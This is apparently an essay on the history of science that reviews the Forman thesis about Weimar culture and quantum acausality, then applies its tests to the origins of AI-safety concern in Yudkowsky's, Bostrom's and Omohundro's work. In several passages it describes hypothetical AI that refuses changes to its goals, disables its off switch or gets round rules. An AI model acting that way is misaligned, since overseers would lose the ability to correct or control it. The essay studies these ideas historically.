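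Max Born, who introduced this use of probability, wrote that he was inclined to give up determinism in the atomic world. A few months later Werner Heisenberg declared that quantum mechanics had definitively shown the law of causality to be invalid. Kojevnikov (2022), in *Revisiting the Forman Thesis*, contrasts these strong claims with the formulas, which are only statistical. Someone can accept every formula and still suppose that unknown causes determine where each electron lands. Physicists proposed theories of this kind in the 1920s, and Schiemann thinks physical reasons alone can't explain why nearly everyone had dropped them soon after 1928, which would leave room for a social cause.

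### Forman's three steps

Forman knew the sources unusually well. In the early 1960s he had worked with Thomas Kuhn and John Heilbron on an archive for the history of quantum physics, microfilming letters and manuscripts and interviewing about 100 physicists. Carson, Kojevnikov and Trischler (2011) describe this project in *The Forman Thesis*, their introduction to a volume that reprints and reassesses his article.

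The argument begins with the culture of the Weimar Republic, the German state founded after the defeat of 1918. Inflation destroyed much of the middle class's savings, and many educated Germans blamed materialism and faith in technology for the disaster. They turned to *Lebensphilosophie*, the "philosophy of life", which valued intuition above analysis. Many physicists read its most popular book, Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918–1922). Spengler associated causality with numbers and the dissection of concepts, called it destructive, and contrasted it with a world of chance and unique events. Physicists had supported the war enthusiastically, and the public had expected a great deal from scientific weapons. After the defeat, physicists feared for their prestige.

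Forman then examined what physicists told this public. German professors regularly gave addresses to colleagues from every faculty, and Forman found physicists changing how they described their work in them. One of his most striking examples was the applied mathematician Richard von Mises. In notes to a 1921 speech, von Mises wrote that within the next few centuries people would very probably pull down Western culture, which had spent five centuries building on knowledge and achievement. He added cheerfully that there was still room for generations of work before nightfall. Forman opened his article with a remark from Gustav Mie's inaugural lecture at Freiburg on 26 January 1925. Mie found it interesting that even physics, though bound to experiment, followed paths parallel to intellectual movements elsewhere.

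Finally, Forman dated the physicists' rejections of causality. Franz Exner in Vienna questioned it in 1919 and the mathematician Hermann Weyl in 1920, and others followed before quantum mechanics existed. Walther Nernst, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, did so in an address as rector of Berlin University, published in revised form in 1922. He compared the strict principle of causality to Spanish boots, an instrument of torture, and said that scientists now had a duty to loosen them so that philosophy could walk freely. He added in a footnote that, if he was right, physics and theology had come strikingly close. In 1923 Max Planck, who defended causality, complained that the argument over it was fiercer than it had been for a long time.

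Forman concluded that German physicists had rejected causality mainly to fit their science to the values of the people around them. Rejecting it then turned out to be what they needed to solve the problems of the atom. He therefore gave a social cause for a belief that most physicists in 1971 regarded as true, and credited a culture hostile to physics with part of the success of quantum mechanics.

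### Whether the physicists had reasons of their own

In his doctoral thesis, *An Investigation of the Mathematical Formulation of Quantum Theory* (1978), the historian John Hendry had already studied how physicists moved from causal to acausal theories. In a 1980 article, he accepted that physicists knew what their public valued and that this public disliked causality. But he argued that few had really given causality up, and that those who did had strong reasons within physics.

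Energy in atoms seemed to come in separate amounts, which contradicted classical physics, and Niels Bohr's 1913 atomic theory could not adequately explain experimental results. Physicists whose theories keep failing may well start to doubt principles they had taken for granted.

Hendry also thought Forman had used the wrong documents. A public address shows how a physicist wanted to appear, while research papers and private letters are better evidence of what he thought at work. The physicist Arnold Sommerfeld, for example, wrote about the numbers in atomic physics in a mystical way that suited the period. *Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics*, a conference paper, summarizes Hendry as arguing that nothing in the content of this work came from Weimar culture.

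Schiemann notes that all the physicists on Forman's list cited results from physics when they criticised causality, which counts against the suspicion that they were only paying lip service to the public. But he adds that a physicist who wanted to adapt could do so credibly only by presenting the change as a result of research, so the speeches would contain the same reasons either way. This makes the thesis harder to refute but no more likely, and a historian who dismisses every scientific reason as a disguise can no longer learn anything from the speeches.

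Hendry's explanation does not easily account for the timing. Physicists already knew about quanta before the war, but their criticism of causality became frequent only from 1919. Schiemann thinks Forman was wrong to deny that physicists had sufficient reasons of their own, but agrees with him that earlier critics had usually not questioned whether atomic events obeyed laws, and had never been so numerous. This timing is hard to explain if outside pressure had no effect on the arguments within physics.

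Planck and Einstein defended causality throughout. Kojevnikov doesn't count them as counterexamples, because Forman had discussed them himself and relied on the contrast in his argument. But they faced the same hostile public as Nernst, so that hostility alone can't explain why he gave way and they did not. Politics may be part of the explanation, since Carson and colleagues note that physicists who upheld causality often sided with the progressive forces that supported the Republic.

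### A connection that came later, and a crude mechanism

Two other critics, Kraft and Kroes, argued in 1984 that Forman had projected a later connection back into the early 1920s. We now associate quanta with chance, but according to them this connection became standard among physicists only after 1927. Before then, the main problem was how energy could come in separate amounts when classical physics described continuous change.

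This objection weakens both explanations. If physicists in 1921 did not connect quanta with the failure of causality, then renouncing causality was not yet a contribution to quantum theory, and Forman has to do more to show that Weimar culture affected the theory's content. For the same reason, Hendry can't simply say that puzzles about quanta drove physicists to give up causality.

One theory did connect the two before 1925. In 1924 Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy is conserved only on average over many atomic events, not in each one. Another critic, Radder, described it in 1983 as the only important acausal theory of the period. Physicists were divided over it. Erwin Schrödinger, who had publicly rejected causality in 1922, was enthusiastic, while Wolfgang Pauli wrote angrily of a "reactionary Copenhagen Putsch". Experiments soon refuted it. The theory that best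 suited Forman's argument therefore failed, and physicists had developed it in Denmark rather than Germany.

Schrödinger and Pauli then changed sides. Schrödinger developed his wave version of quantum mechanics early in 1926. By August he wrote that he no longer liked to assume that individual events were absolutely random, though he had championed the idea four years before. He now emphasised that his theory was *anschaulich*, meaning that people could picture it or grasp it intuitively. Pauli had written in 1925 that he would accept any consequence to keep probability out of the fundamental laws. Late in 1926 he showed that Schrödinger's ψ could give the probability of an electron's position, and he defended the statistical interpretation for the rest of his life.

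The public mood had hardly changed in those months, but each man's work had, and each adopted the philosophy that suited it. Kojevnikov still allows that the culture had an effect, since people who disliked causality also liked whatever was *anschaulich*. In his view, physicists could appeal to the culture in several ways, and they chose the one that helped them most.

Kraft and Kroes were right that Forman's mechanism was too crude. They thought he described physicists much as a behaviourist would, as responding to a stimulus from the public. The historian Norton Wise suggested that we instead see physicists as taking part in their culture and using it as a resource.

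Some evidence shows people responding consciously to the mood. In 1919 Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist at Leiden, wrote to Bohr about an "uncannily intensive reaction against rationalism", even among people who worked in technology and industry. He predicted that "mystical" students would soon drive rational professors to despair, and that warmer teachers who were less clear about the science would have the most influence. The letter suggests that pressure came from students, a more specific mechanism than a hostile public, because professors face their students every week. But it shows only what Ehrenfest expected, not that Bohr acted on it.

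### An older tradition in Vienna

From 1999 the historian Michael Stöltzner developed a rival account in which physicists inherited their doubts about causality from other physicists. He calls this tradition Vienna Indeterminism. It began with Ernst Mach, who held that a causal law states only how quantities depend on one another. On this view, "heat makes a gas expand" means that the gas's volume depends in a certain way on its temperature. Stöltzner (1999) explains in *Vienna indeterminism* that Exner combined this idea with Ludwig Boltzmann's work on atoms and suggested that apparently exact laws might be averages over chance events.

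Tossing a fair coin shows why this was possible. In 100 tosses, the proportion of heads typically differs from half by about 5 percentage points. In a trillion tosses, it typically differs by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. Someone who saw only the totals would think that an exact law produced them. A small bottle of air contains far more than a trillion molecules, so its pressure could be steady even if each molecule's motion were partly random.

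Stöltzner (2002), in *Vienna Indeterminism II*, used this tradition to explain how von Mises and the physicist Philipp Frank could take indeterminism seriously before quantum mechanics. Several of the critics on Forman's list belonged to it or had other early sources for their doubts:

| Critic | Year | Country where he worked | Earlier source for his doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exner | 1919 | Austria | Mach and Boltzmann |
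| Weyl | 1920 | Switzerland | None in Stöltzner's account |
| Schottky | 1921 | Germany | None in Stöltzner's account |
| Nernst | 1922 | Germany | Held a view that Exner had already developed |
| von Mises | 1922 | Germany | The Viennese tradition |
| Schrödinger | 1922 | Switzerland | The Viennese tradition |
| Senftleben | 1924 | Germany | None in Stöltzner's account |
| Bohr | 1924 | Denmark | None in Stöltzner's account |
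| Reichenbach | 1925 | Germany | His own doctoral thesis of 1915 |

Stöltzner shows in *Did Reichenbach anticipate quantum mechanical indeterminism?* that Reichenbach's thesis already supplemented the principle of causality with a principle of probability. Reichenbach wrote the thesis three years before Germany's defeat, so the defeat can't have prompted it.

Van Strien weakens the thesis in a different way. She argues that physicists before the twentieth century more often expected determinism to be true than established it, and that Mach and Boltzmann treated it as an assumption researchers have to make, not as a fact about the world. People came to see classical physics as deterministic throughout only later, when they contrasted it with quantum mechanics. If so, the critics of 1919 to 1925 gave up less than it now seems, and less pressure would have been enough to make them do it.

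Neither historian explains why the idea that laws might be statistical spread when it did. A tradition can explain where Schrödinger found the idea, but Boltzmann had published his lectures on gases in the 1890s, and physicists in other cities took up the idea only after the war. The most plausible explanation is that the Viennese had the idea before the public mood made other people receptive to it. In that case, the Viennese tradition, an internal cause, mainly explains the idea's content, while the public mood, an external cause, mainly explains its spread.

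### The same equations before different audiences

Forman extended his argument to countries where physicists used the same quantum mechanics as in Germany but faced a different public. In Britain, people were much less hostile to science, and physicists were less committed to the claim that causality had failed. American physicists were mostly indifferent to the question.

Kojevnikov contrasts Germany with Soviet Russia, where educated people after the revolution admired science and progress, and Marxist philosophers would not allow anyone to doubt causality. When Abram Joffe, the most powerful organiser of Soviet physics, explained quantum mechanics to a Marxist audience, he reversed almost every claim his German colleagues had made. Many Germans had called the theory acausal and *anschaulich* (possible to picture), and said that it preserved the individuality of particles. Joffe called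 it statistical but causal, said nobody could picture it, and emphasised that particles lost their individuality, which appealed to believers in collectivism.

The Soviet comparison is the best evidence for Forman, but it supports only part of his claim. *Forman Thesis and the Reception of Quantum Mechanics* distinguishes a strong version, in which Weimar culture made physicists look for an acausal theory and so helped produce quantum mechanics, from a weak version, in which the culture explains why physicists interpreted the same equations as acausal. The comparison supports the weak version but can't support the strong one, because Joffe was interpreting equations that other people had already written.

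Forman came close to the weak version in a 1984 article, in which he concluded that quantum mechanics had little connection with the philosophical lessons physicists drew from it. Physicists read into it whatever their culture obliged them to want. But he did not withdraw the stronger claim. In *The Reception of the Forman Thesis in Modernity and Postmodernity*, Forman (2022) still describes his thesis as the claim that a sense of crisis made physicists long for a quantum mechanics without causality, look for one and welcome it when it came. He admits that few historians and even fewer philosophers have affirmed it. He explains their response culturally too, since he thinks the thesis still troubles them because they remain attached to a myth that scientific disciplines govern themselves.

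Forman has also criticized the Viennese alternative. *An Empirico-Critical Examination of “Vienna Indeterminism”*, the outline of his 2021–22 fellowship project at CHSTM, a consortium for the history of science, describes that alternative as an attempt to restore the intellectual independence of physics. He planned to test it against the evidence. His suspicion about its motives is not itself a reason to reject it, because the motives behind a claim don't determine whether it is true.

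In the 2011 volume, which grew out of a 2007 conference in Vancouver, Carson and colleagues report that opposition declined as historians found more cases in which culture seemed to influence science, until the general idea hardly seemed to need proof. That is a weak reason to believe Forman's claim about Weimar, since the general idea could be right and his example wrong. The volume's contributors still disagreed about how uniform Weimar culture was. It produced the modernist Bauhaus school of design, where physicists could have found allies, as well as Spengler. In 2022 Kojevnikov thought it anachronistic to call the thesis controversial, while Forman complained of having so few supporters. Both can be right, because Kojevnikov means the general lesson about culture and science, and Forman means his particular claim about the physicists.

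### Four tests and what they ask of AI safety

The dispute produced four tests, which concern timing, a documented mechanism, comparison with people outside the setting, and rival intellectual ancestry.

Forman relied on timing because a theory that does not yet exist can't be anyone's reason for a belief. For AI safety, a historian would have to check whether each founder's earliest dated document worrying about machines with the wrong goals came before that founder learned rational-agent theory. It would also help to know whether researchers kept the worry after they stopped using the theory. However, the physicists' doubts about causality came before quantum mechanics and after Boltzmann's statistics. Similarly, a founder who worried before learning rational-agent theory could have got the worry from other ideas, so the historian also needs to know what else the founder had read.

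To document a mechanism, a historian of AI safety would need something like Ehrenfest's letter, plus evidence that somebody acted on it. They would look for private messages in which founders, recruits or donors connected the choice of problem with what their friends, employers or funders wanted. Public essays are less useful, since people write them to persuade. Schrödinger's case suggests also checking whether people's views changed when their setting changed or when their own research did. The historian should say beforehand what kind of document would count against the mechanism. Otherwise, every technical argument will look like a cover for social motives.

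British and Soviet physicists were a useful comparison because they had the same equations as the Germans but a different public. For AI safety, the historian would look for people who had either the founders' theory or their background, but not both. It would be best to choose these people before finding out what they feared, and they must be independent of the founders. Four of the nine critics of causality in the table worked outside Germany, but Bohr, for one, corresponded constantly with German physicists, so his doubts are poor evidence of what someone would think without their influence.

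The test of ancestry is whether the founders inherited their worry from older writers, in which case they needed neither the theory nor their particular social position to reach it. Norbert Wiener had warned about machines in 1960, and the founders grew up with science fiction. To show inheritance, a historian would have to establish who read whom, because people can reach similar views separately. Giovanelli (2025) finds in *Parallel Convergences* that the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who came from a rival school, had arrived at major tenets of Vienna Indeterminism by 1936. The historian would also have to check which dangers the older writers feared. If they worried as much about rulers who owned the machines as about the machines themselves, their influence could not explain why AI safety's founders took up only one of these worries.

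## Whether the worry about misaligned AI came before the theory and outlasted it

The timing test is whether the founders worried about misalignment before they learned rational-agent theory, and whether they kept worrying after they stopped relying on it. We can apply the test to Yudkowsky because he has written a lot since his youth, and much of it survives with dates.

Dates alone don't show whether an argument depends on a theory, since people can borrow a theory's words without its reasoning. One way to tell is to remove the theory from the argument and see whether the conclusion still follows. If a general says that attacking at dawn has "high utility" because the enemy will be asleep, the argument still works without the word "utility". But someone who argues that a 10 per cent risk of being switched off justifies spending a week on disabling the switch needs the theory, because the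 argument depends on multiplying the risk by the loss.

### An institute for speeding AI up

On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) to the Extropians' mailing list. He wanted to use open-source development to start an AI industry, with a target date of 2010 for a smarter-than-human intelligence. He planned to get there with a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until, in his words, it "can decide what to do next". In May he announced a design for such a program, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* (2000), and told readers that the theory of general intelligence had arrived.

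He founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI, in the same year. According to MIRI's *Mission and Strategy Update* (2024), the original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

This plan does not rely on expected-utility reasoning. The assumption about morality even goes against the theory, which places no limit on what an agent may value.

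The plan is also a problem for explanations that start from the founders' ideology. Yudkowsky already had the Extropian hope for superhuman machines, and it led him to try to build one as fast as he could. In late 1999 someone had posted to the list an imaginary timeline, *The next 100 months*, in which a "Singularity Institute" tests an AI in 2007 and another foundation denounces it, "as usual", in a press release.

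### Friendly AI as a precaution

The worry appeared within months of MIRI's founding. In April 2001, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky reminded the mailing list that he had interrupted his design the previous September to write a small supplementary paper. After eight months the paper was 740 kilobytes long, more than twice the size of the rest of the design. MIRI dates its shift of focus to around 2003, so Yudkowsky, one of its founders, was working on the problem well before it became the organisation's priority.

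He published the paper that June as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). By "Friendly" he meant benevolent. A later summary, *Creating Friendly AI*, describes a goal system that contains only decisions, beliefs and "supergoals". Friendliness is the only supergoal, and the AI values everything else, including improving itself, only to the extent that it predicts this will lead to Friendliness.

This is close to expected-utility theory in home-made terms. Suppose we give an outcome a utility of 1 if it achieves the supergoal and 0 if it doesn't. An act with a 70 per cent chance of achieving it then has an expected utility of

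0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

which is just the probability of success. In this simple case, an AI that ranks acts by how likely they are to lead to its supergoal is ranking them by expected utility.

Without this structure the 2001 design would fail, because nothing would keep the AI from wanting power or self-improvement for its own sake. So the remedy depends on the theory. It is harder to say whether the theory produced the worry. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky recalled that he was 20 when he admitted there was a problem, which fits the start of work in September 2000. His first thought was "What if the programmers don't get it right on the first try?" He then immediately thought that a self-modifying expected-utility maximiser would not let anyone change its utility function. He added, "I knew the math, but I didn't know the standard names."

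If he remembered correctly, he was worried about mistakes before he applied the theory, if only by a moment. He concluded from the theory that a mistake would be permanent. The theory contributed a lot, because a mistake the programmers could correct later would not have been very dangerous.

### The insight of late 2002

In 2001, Yudkowsky was not yet convinced that a superintelligence could have a disastrous goal. In his 2008 essay *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that he had recommended Friendly AI at the time only to be on the safe side. He did not think he knew whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

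He then described what changed his mind. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and he saw the two as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. He was also trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that worked backwards in time. C had to happen, so B had to happen before it, and A before B. The effect neither evolved nor thought, but it narrowed the range of possible outcomes. This third example led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". He then saw that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and filled the universe with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run. In a related essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he dated this realisation to late 2002.

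Yudkowsky called the insight an enlightenment "over and above the notion of an agent trying to achieve its goals". This seems to count against the formal-lineage explanation, which says that a theory of agents pursuing goals caused the worry. He explained that the word "goal" makes people imagine something that wants things, so they expect the AI to wonder whether its goals are wise or to realise that its programmers meant something else. These expectations make little sense for a physical process that simply steers events towards one outcome.

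A defender of the formal lineage can reply that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention wanting either, and applies to anything whose choices obey the axioms. On this reading, Yudkowsky had abandoned the everyday idea of an agent and kept the mathematical one. His own description supports this, since he pictured a model linking actions to outcomes and "the utility function over the outcomes". With a different function, the optimiser would steer the future somewhere else.

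The reply saves only part of the explanation. By his own account, Yudkowsky had known the mathematics since he was 20. He had also already grasped that a machine will protect its goals, which is one case of what Bostrom later called instrumental convergence. He needed about two more years to accept the orthogonality thesis, that those goals could be almost anything. This thesis had been consistent with the theory all along, but evolutionary biology and a piece of fiction finally persuaded him. The theory was therefore not enough for this founder, though it may have been necessary, since without it he might not have understood what his fictional device implied for AI.

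His social position doesn't explain the change well either. He wrote that he had been "raised in technophilia" and had once thought the future indestructible, so his upbringing delayed the worry. His peers discouraged it too. Researchers who hoped to build general AI respected people who had written code or were about to, and he recalled that saying "I'm not ready to write code" lost a person a lot of status. His background does help explain why he was thinking about superhuman machines at all.

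### How far to trust the recollection

Only Yudkowsky could have told this story, but he wrote it about six years after the event. He admitted that he couldn't stand to read his old work, that people who had been present had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events "let alone what year". The timing test depends on that order. His date of late 2002 may be right, but a message or draft from that winter would be much better evidence.

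The account may also make reasons look more important than they were. Yudkowsky was writing for readers who wanted to learn to think better, and a sudden insight makes a better lesson than a donor's awkward question or weariness with a failing design. He does mention that after he published a draft on the structure of intelligence in 2002, a reader called Emil Gilliam suggested that his AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers would find a completely alien design too hard to understand. He doesn't credit the objection for his later change of mind, though it pointed in the same direction.

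He had less reason to invent the science-fiction story, which he called an "embarrassing confession", and historians tend to trust testimony more when it embarrasses the witness. His claim to have been a fool until then deserves more suspicion, because converts often exaggerate how wrong they used to be. Eight months of work and 740 kilobytes are a lot for a mere precaution, so his concern probably grew more gradually than the essays suggest.

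### Paperclips, smiling faces and who gets a vote

Bostrom published his paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which appeared in a volume about decision making in humans and AI, according to LessWrong Wiki's reading list *Singularity paper*. He imagined a superintelligence whose only goal was to make as many paperclips as possible and that would resist any attempt to change that goal. The argument has two premises: a machine's motives need not resemble ours, and a capable system will act on whatever motives it has. It uses no probabilities or axioms, so it doesn't depend on expected-utility theory. Bostrom also used Yudkowsky's word "supergoal", so we can't assume the two men reached the worry independently.

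In the same paper, one of the field's earliest texts, Bostrom mentioned that a superintelligence's creators might build it to serve only themselves instead of humanity. The founders had therefore thought of the danger of power concentration, and we need to explain why they did not pursue it.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper proposes that an AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Some critics wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles. He argued against this by asking readers to imagine human values as a sum of 245 components, of which such a list might capture ten.

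In an invented example, locking everyone indoors scores 10 for safety and 0 for liberty, while ordinary life scores 8 for safety and 9 for liberty. Adding the two scores, people prefer ordinary life by 17 to 10. An AI that values only safety locks everyone indoors because that option scores higher on safety.

We could make this point about liberty without mathematics, but the sum makes it general, because the AI will ignore whatever its makers leave out, however long their list. The argument doesn't use probabilities, so it needs utility but not *expected* utility. Yudkowsky himself noted that human psychology is not based on utility functions.

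Yudkowsky also discusses in the paper who should control the AI. He wrote that its programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and he imagined a man called Dennis who thinks it fair that he himself should own the world. But he described arguing about what the AI should want as "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution", because he thought that without a technical solution, the designers' intentions would not affect the outcome.

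A founder is on record giving this reason, at the time, for putting power concentration second. The reason is internal, but it comes from a belief about how hard machines are to control, and the axioms of rational choice imply nothing about that. It also gives no reason to neglect obedient machines like the ruler's drones.

Omohundro published the derivation of dangerous behaviour from economic rationality only in 2007 and 2008. The texts come in this order:

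| Date | Text or event | When we have the evidence from | Work done by expected-utility reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | Plan to speed AI up | The time | None |
| September 2000 to June 2001 | Yudkowsky's first work on Friendly AI | The time, with reasons recalled in 2004 | Shapes the remedy, and perhaps explains why mistakes would last |
| Late 2002 | Yudkowsky's change of mind | 2008 | Supplies the utility function, but biology and fiction prompt the insight |
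| 2003 | Bostrom's paperclip example | The time | None |
| 2004 | Coherent extrapolated volition | The time | Utility does some work, probability none |
| 2007–2008 | Omohundro's drives | The time | Carries the argument |

These dates do not fit a strict version of the formal-lineage explanation, in which the founders started from the axioms and deduced the danger. They do fit a looser version, in which the founders absorbed the idea of a machine that pursues a goal from AI textbooks and the surrounding culture, and worked out the mathematics later. But this version gives the theorems a much smaller role, and the founders could have found a similar idea in older warnings, from Samuel Butler's to I. J. Good's.

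### The arguments changed and the concern remained

By the late 2010s, people inside the field had noticed that its members no longer agreed on why they were worried. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, compared newer arguments with those in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom had focused on misalignment, assumed that one AI system would suddenly leap ahead of all the others, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. The leap mattered because gradual progress would give people time to learn from trial and error, and other systems of similar ability could keep a dangerous one in check.

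Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden leap in AI capabilities but still focused on misalignment. They argued that badly aligned systems could spread through the economy until human values gradually lost their influence. Others based their arguments on misuse, war between great powers, or competition that would wear away human values. Adamczewski observed that these newer arguments were generally less detailed, and that the dangers unrelated to misalignment were rarely existential in scale.

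In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, warned the effective altruists in his audience to watch for "justification drift". If their interest in AI stayed constant while their reasons for it changed, he said, this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. He compared such drift to a car's "check engine light", but he did not claim to have found any.

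Charitably, the worry lasted because several good arguments lead to the same conclusion. Someone who feared nuclear weapons in the 1930s might have mentioned accidents, a surprise attack or an arms race, and changed her emphasis as she learned more physics, but her worry would still have been reasonable. A more suspicious explanation is that something other than the arguments sustained the worry. Garfinkel suggested several possibilities, including that AI is fun to talk about, that it is an interestingly contrarian answer to the question of what matters most, and that it had become part of the community's culture. He added that sceptical AI researchers seldom took the time to explain their objections in detail, so outsiders were unlikely to correct the community if its views went astray.

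To choose between the readings, we need to separate what people believed from what they did. Suppose a researcher will work on any danger with more than a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation. The argument from a sudden leap persuades her that the chance is 20 per cent. Later she loses faith in the leap and lowers her estimate to 4 per cent. She keeps working on AI, so an observer sees no change, though her estimate has fallen by four-fifths. We should worry if her estimate instead stays near 20 per cent each time an argument fails, because new arguments would have to make up the loss almost exactly.

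Some estimates of the risk did change. Rohin Shah's newsletter *AN #80* summarised conversations between the research group AI Impacts and four researchers, including Shah. The four were "relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk" and fairly hopeful that people would solve the problem as evidence accumulated. AI Impacts had chosen optimistic people, so they don't represent the field. Garfinkel continued to criticise the classic arguments, but in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2020) he still supported expanding the field. In 2018 he had estimated that probably fewer than 100 people worldwide worked on the technical or governance problems with the very long term in mind. Someone who gave the danger a modest probability could think that too few. But we would also expect people with friends and jobs in the field to support expanding it.

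The group's membership may have changed rather than anyone's views. One commenter on Adamczewski's post pointed out that some people in 2010 surely already thought the main risk was bad people using AI. They might have been outside the group then and joined it by 2019. A survey of the group would appear to show justification drift, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Some of the "new" arguments were also old. In 2004 Yudkowsky described an AI that is trained to make people smile and learns a goal it can satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The example resembles later concerns about what systems learn in training, since it does not depend on the programmers writing down the wrong goal. We can call a justification new only after checking that the founders had not already used it.

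The conclusion also changed somewhat. Readers of Adamczewski's post discussed whether AI could help totalitarian regimes survive, which is a form of power concentration. The view that AI deserved priority persisted, but the range of AI problems under consideration was widening.

This is also only an indirect test of rational-agent theory, because the sudden leap was the premise that most clearly lost support. By 2019 some researchers were also criticising the step from consistent preferences to relentless maximising, but research on agent theory declined mainly after 2020.

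### How to code the mailing lists

Two mailing lists provide better evidence for the early years. The archive of the Extropians' list begins before the institute did and records the author, date and time of each message. SL4, which Yudkowsky set up for people who already took the singularity seriously, covers the period when he changed his mind. Messages are safer evidence than web pages, which their authors can revise. One surviving copy of *The Plan to Singularity*, for example, has a modification date of April 2001, more than a year after the announcement.

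A historian could take every message about AI from, say, 1996 to 2006 and record several things about it:

- whether the writer fears that an AI will pursue harmful goals;
- whether the writer fears that people will use AI to gain power over others;
- what reason the writer gives, and whether expected-utility reasoning passes the deletion test or only supplies vocabulary;
- whom the writer is answering, and whether that person had already expressed either fear.

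Coders would have to look for reasoning rather than particular words. A search for "utility" could miss Yudkowsky's 2001 goal system, because he had invented his own terms. Two people should code each message separately, without seeing its author or date, so that they don't find the theory just because they expect it.

They should also report how much their agreement exceeds chance. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 messages, but each marks 85 as expressing no fear. They would agree on 74.5 per cent by luck alone (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15). The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

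(0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

This is much less impressive than 90 per cent, and a historian might want to write clearer instructions before going on.

The codes would then help with confounding. The historian would find people who had not yet expressed a fear of misalignment, and divide them by whether they had used the theory and whether they regularly exchanged messages with someone who was already worried. These invented figures show how many in each group might later come to fear misalignment:

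| | Corresponded with worried members | Did not correspond with them |
|---|---|---|
| Had used the theory | 25% | 22% |
| Had not used the theory | 7% | 5% |

Such figures would favour the formal lineage, since using the theory makes a large difference to whether people come to worry and correspondence makes a small one. If the two middle figures were swapped, so that 7 per cent of the theory's users outside the circle came to worry and 22 per cent of non-users inside it did, they would favour an explanation based on networks. The historian would still need to read the exchanges, though, because people in the circle may have persuaded each other with good arguments.

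The second code is most relevant to the neglect of power concentration. If members raised the danger and others answered that nobody could control such a machine anyway, as Yudkowsky argued in 2004, the historian would have found an internal reason for the neglect. If their messages got no reply, or if members trusted the people likely to own the machines, a social explanation would be more plausible.

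The archives are incomplete, and no coding scheme can correct for that. Many people read mailing lists without posting, and others talked privately or at conferences. Someone might have learned decision theory at 15 and first mentioned it at 25, so an idea's first appearance in the archives shows only that its author had it by then.

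## What people with other training or another background worried about

Dated messages can show when a founder began to worry, but not whether the theory or the founders' social circle mattered more. A comparison like the one historians made between German, British and Soviet physicists can help if we find people who were exposed to only the theory or only the circle.

In this comparison, people count as using rational-agent theory if they reason with expected utility or game theory in their own writing, and as part of the founders' circle if they exchanged ideas with Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the Extropians around them. If the formal-lineage explanation is right, people who use the theory should worry about machines with the wrong goals whether or not they belong to the circle. If the founders'-position explanation is right, people in the circle should have this worry whether or not they use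 the theory, and outsiders should mostly worry about something else.

### What economists did with the same mathematics

In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) start from the same rational machine as Omohundro, but ask what rules should govern an economy where many such machines deal with one another. Wellman had spent years working on programs that trade in markets.

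When the paper came out, Parkes told Harvard's engineering school that AI and economics share a language of utility, probability and "reasoning about others". The expected-utility formula contains only one agent, so the reasoning about others has to come from game theory. His example was the revelation principle, a result in mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good outcome. Roughly, if one set of rules can produce an outcome, so can another set that asks people what they want and makes honesty their best policy.

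Suppose several delivery robots want the same charging slot. Each submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A robot that values the slot at 10 euros should bid 10. If the best rival bid is 7, it wins and gains 3 euros. Bidding 6 would have lost it the slot. If the best rival bid is 12, it loses and pays nothing. Bidding 13 would have won the slot for 12 euros, 2 more than it was worth to the robot. The slot goes to the robot that values it most, and the designer doesn't need to know or change the robots' goals.

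A mechanism designer expects agents to have their own goals and writes rules that work anyway. Bostrom worried about agents' goals because he imagined an agent that could get around the rules. An auction offers no protection against a robot that can drive its rivals off the road or rewrite the auctioneer's software. People who accept the same axioms can disagree about whether to work on the goals or the rules, because whether the rules will hold does not follow from the axioms.

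This is weak evidence against a strict formal lineage. Parkes and Wellman had little reason to discuss human extinction in a review article about markets, so their silence does not mean they thought the danger was not real.

In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a 2012 timeline of early ideas about dangerous AI, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, quotes lectures that von Neumann gave in 1948 and 1949. Von Neumann said that simple automata can only build automata simpler than themselves, but that above a certain level of complexity the process can become "explosive", with each machine building more capable ones. He had already proved the expected-utility theorem with Morgenstern, so he had both of the ideas that the later argument about dangerous AI combined. Yet in the passages Muehlhauser quotes, he does not ask what goals such machines would have. Computers were only a few years old, and the danger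 that preoccupied him was the Soviet Union.

### An economist inside the circle

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, knew both the theory and the people working on it. He posted to the Extropians' list in the 1990s, was a research associate of Bostrom's institute, and ran the blog *Overcoming Bias*, where Yudkowsky also wrote. In late 2008 he and Yudkowsky argued there about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" was their word for this rapid self-improvement.

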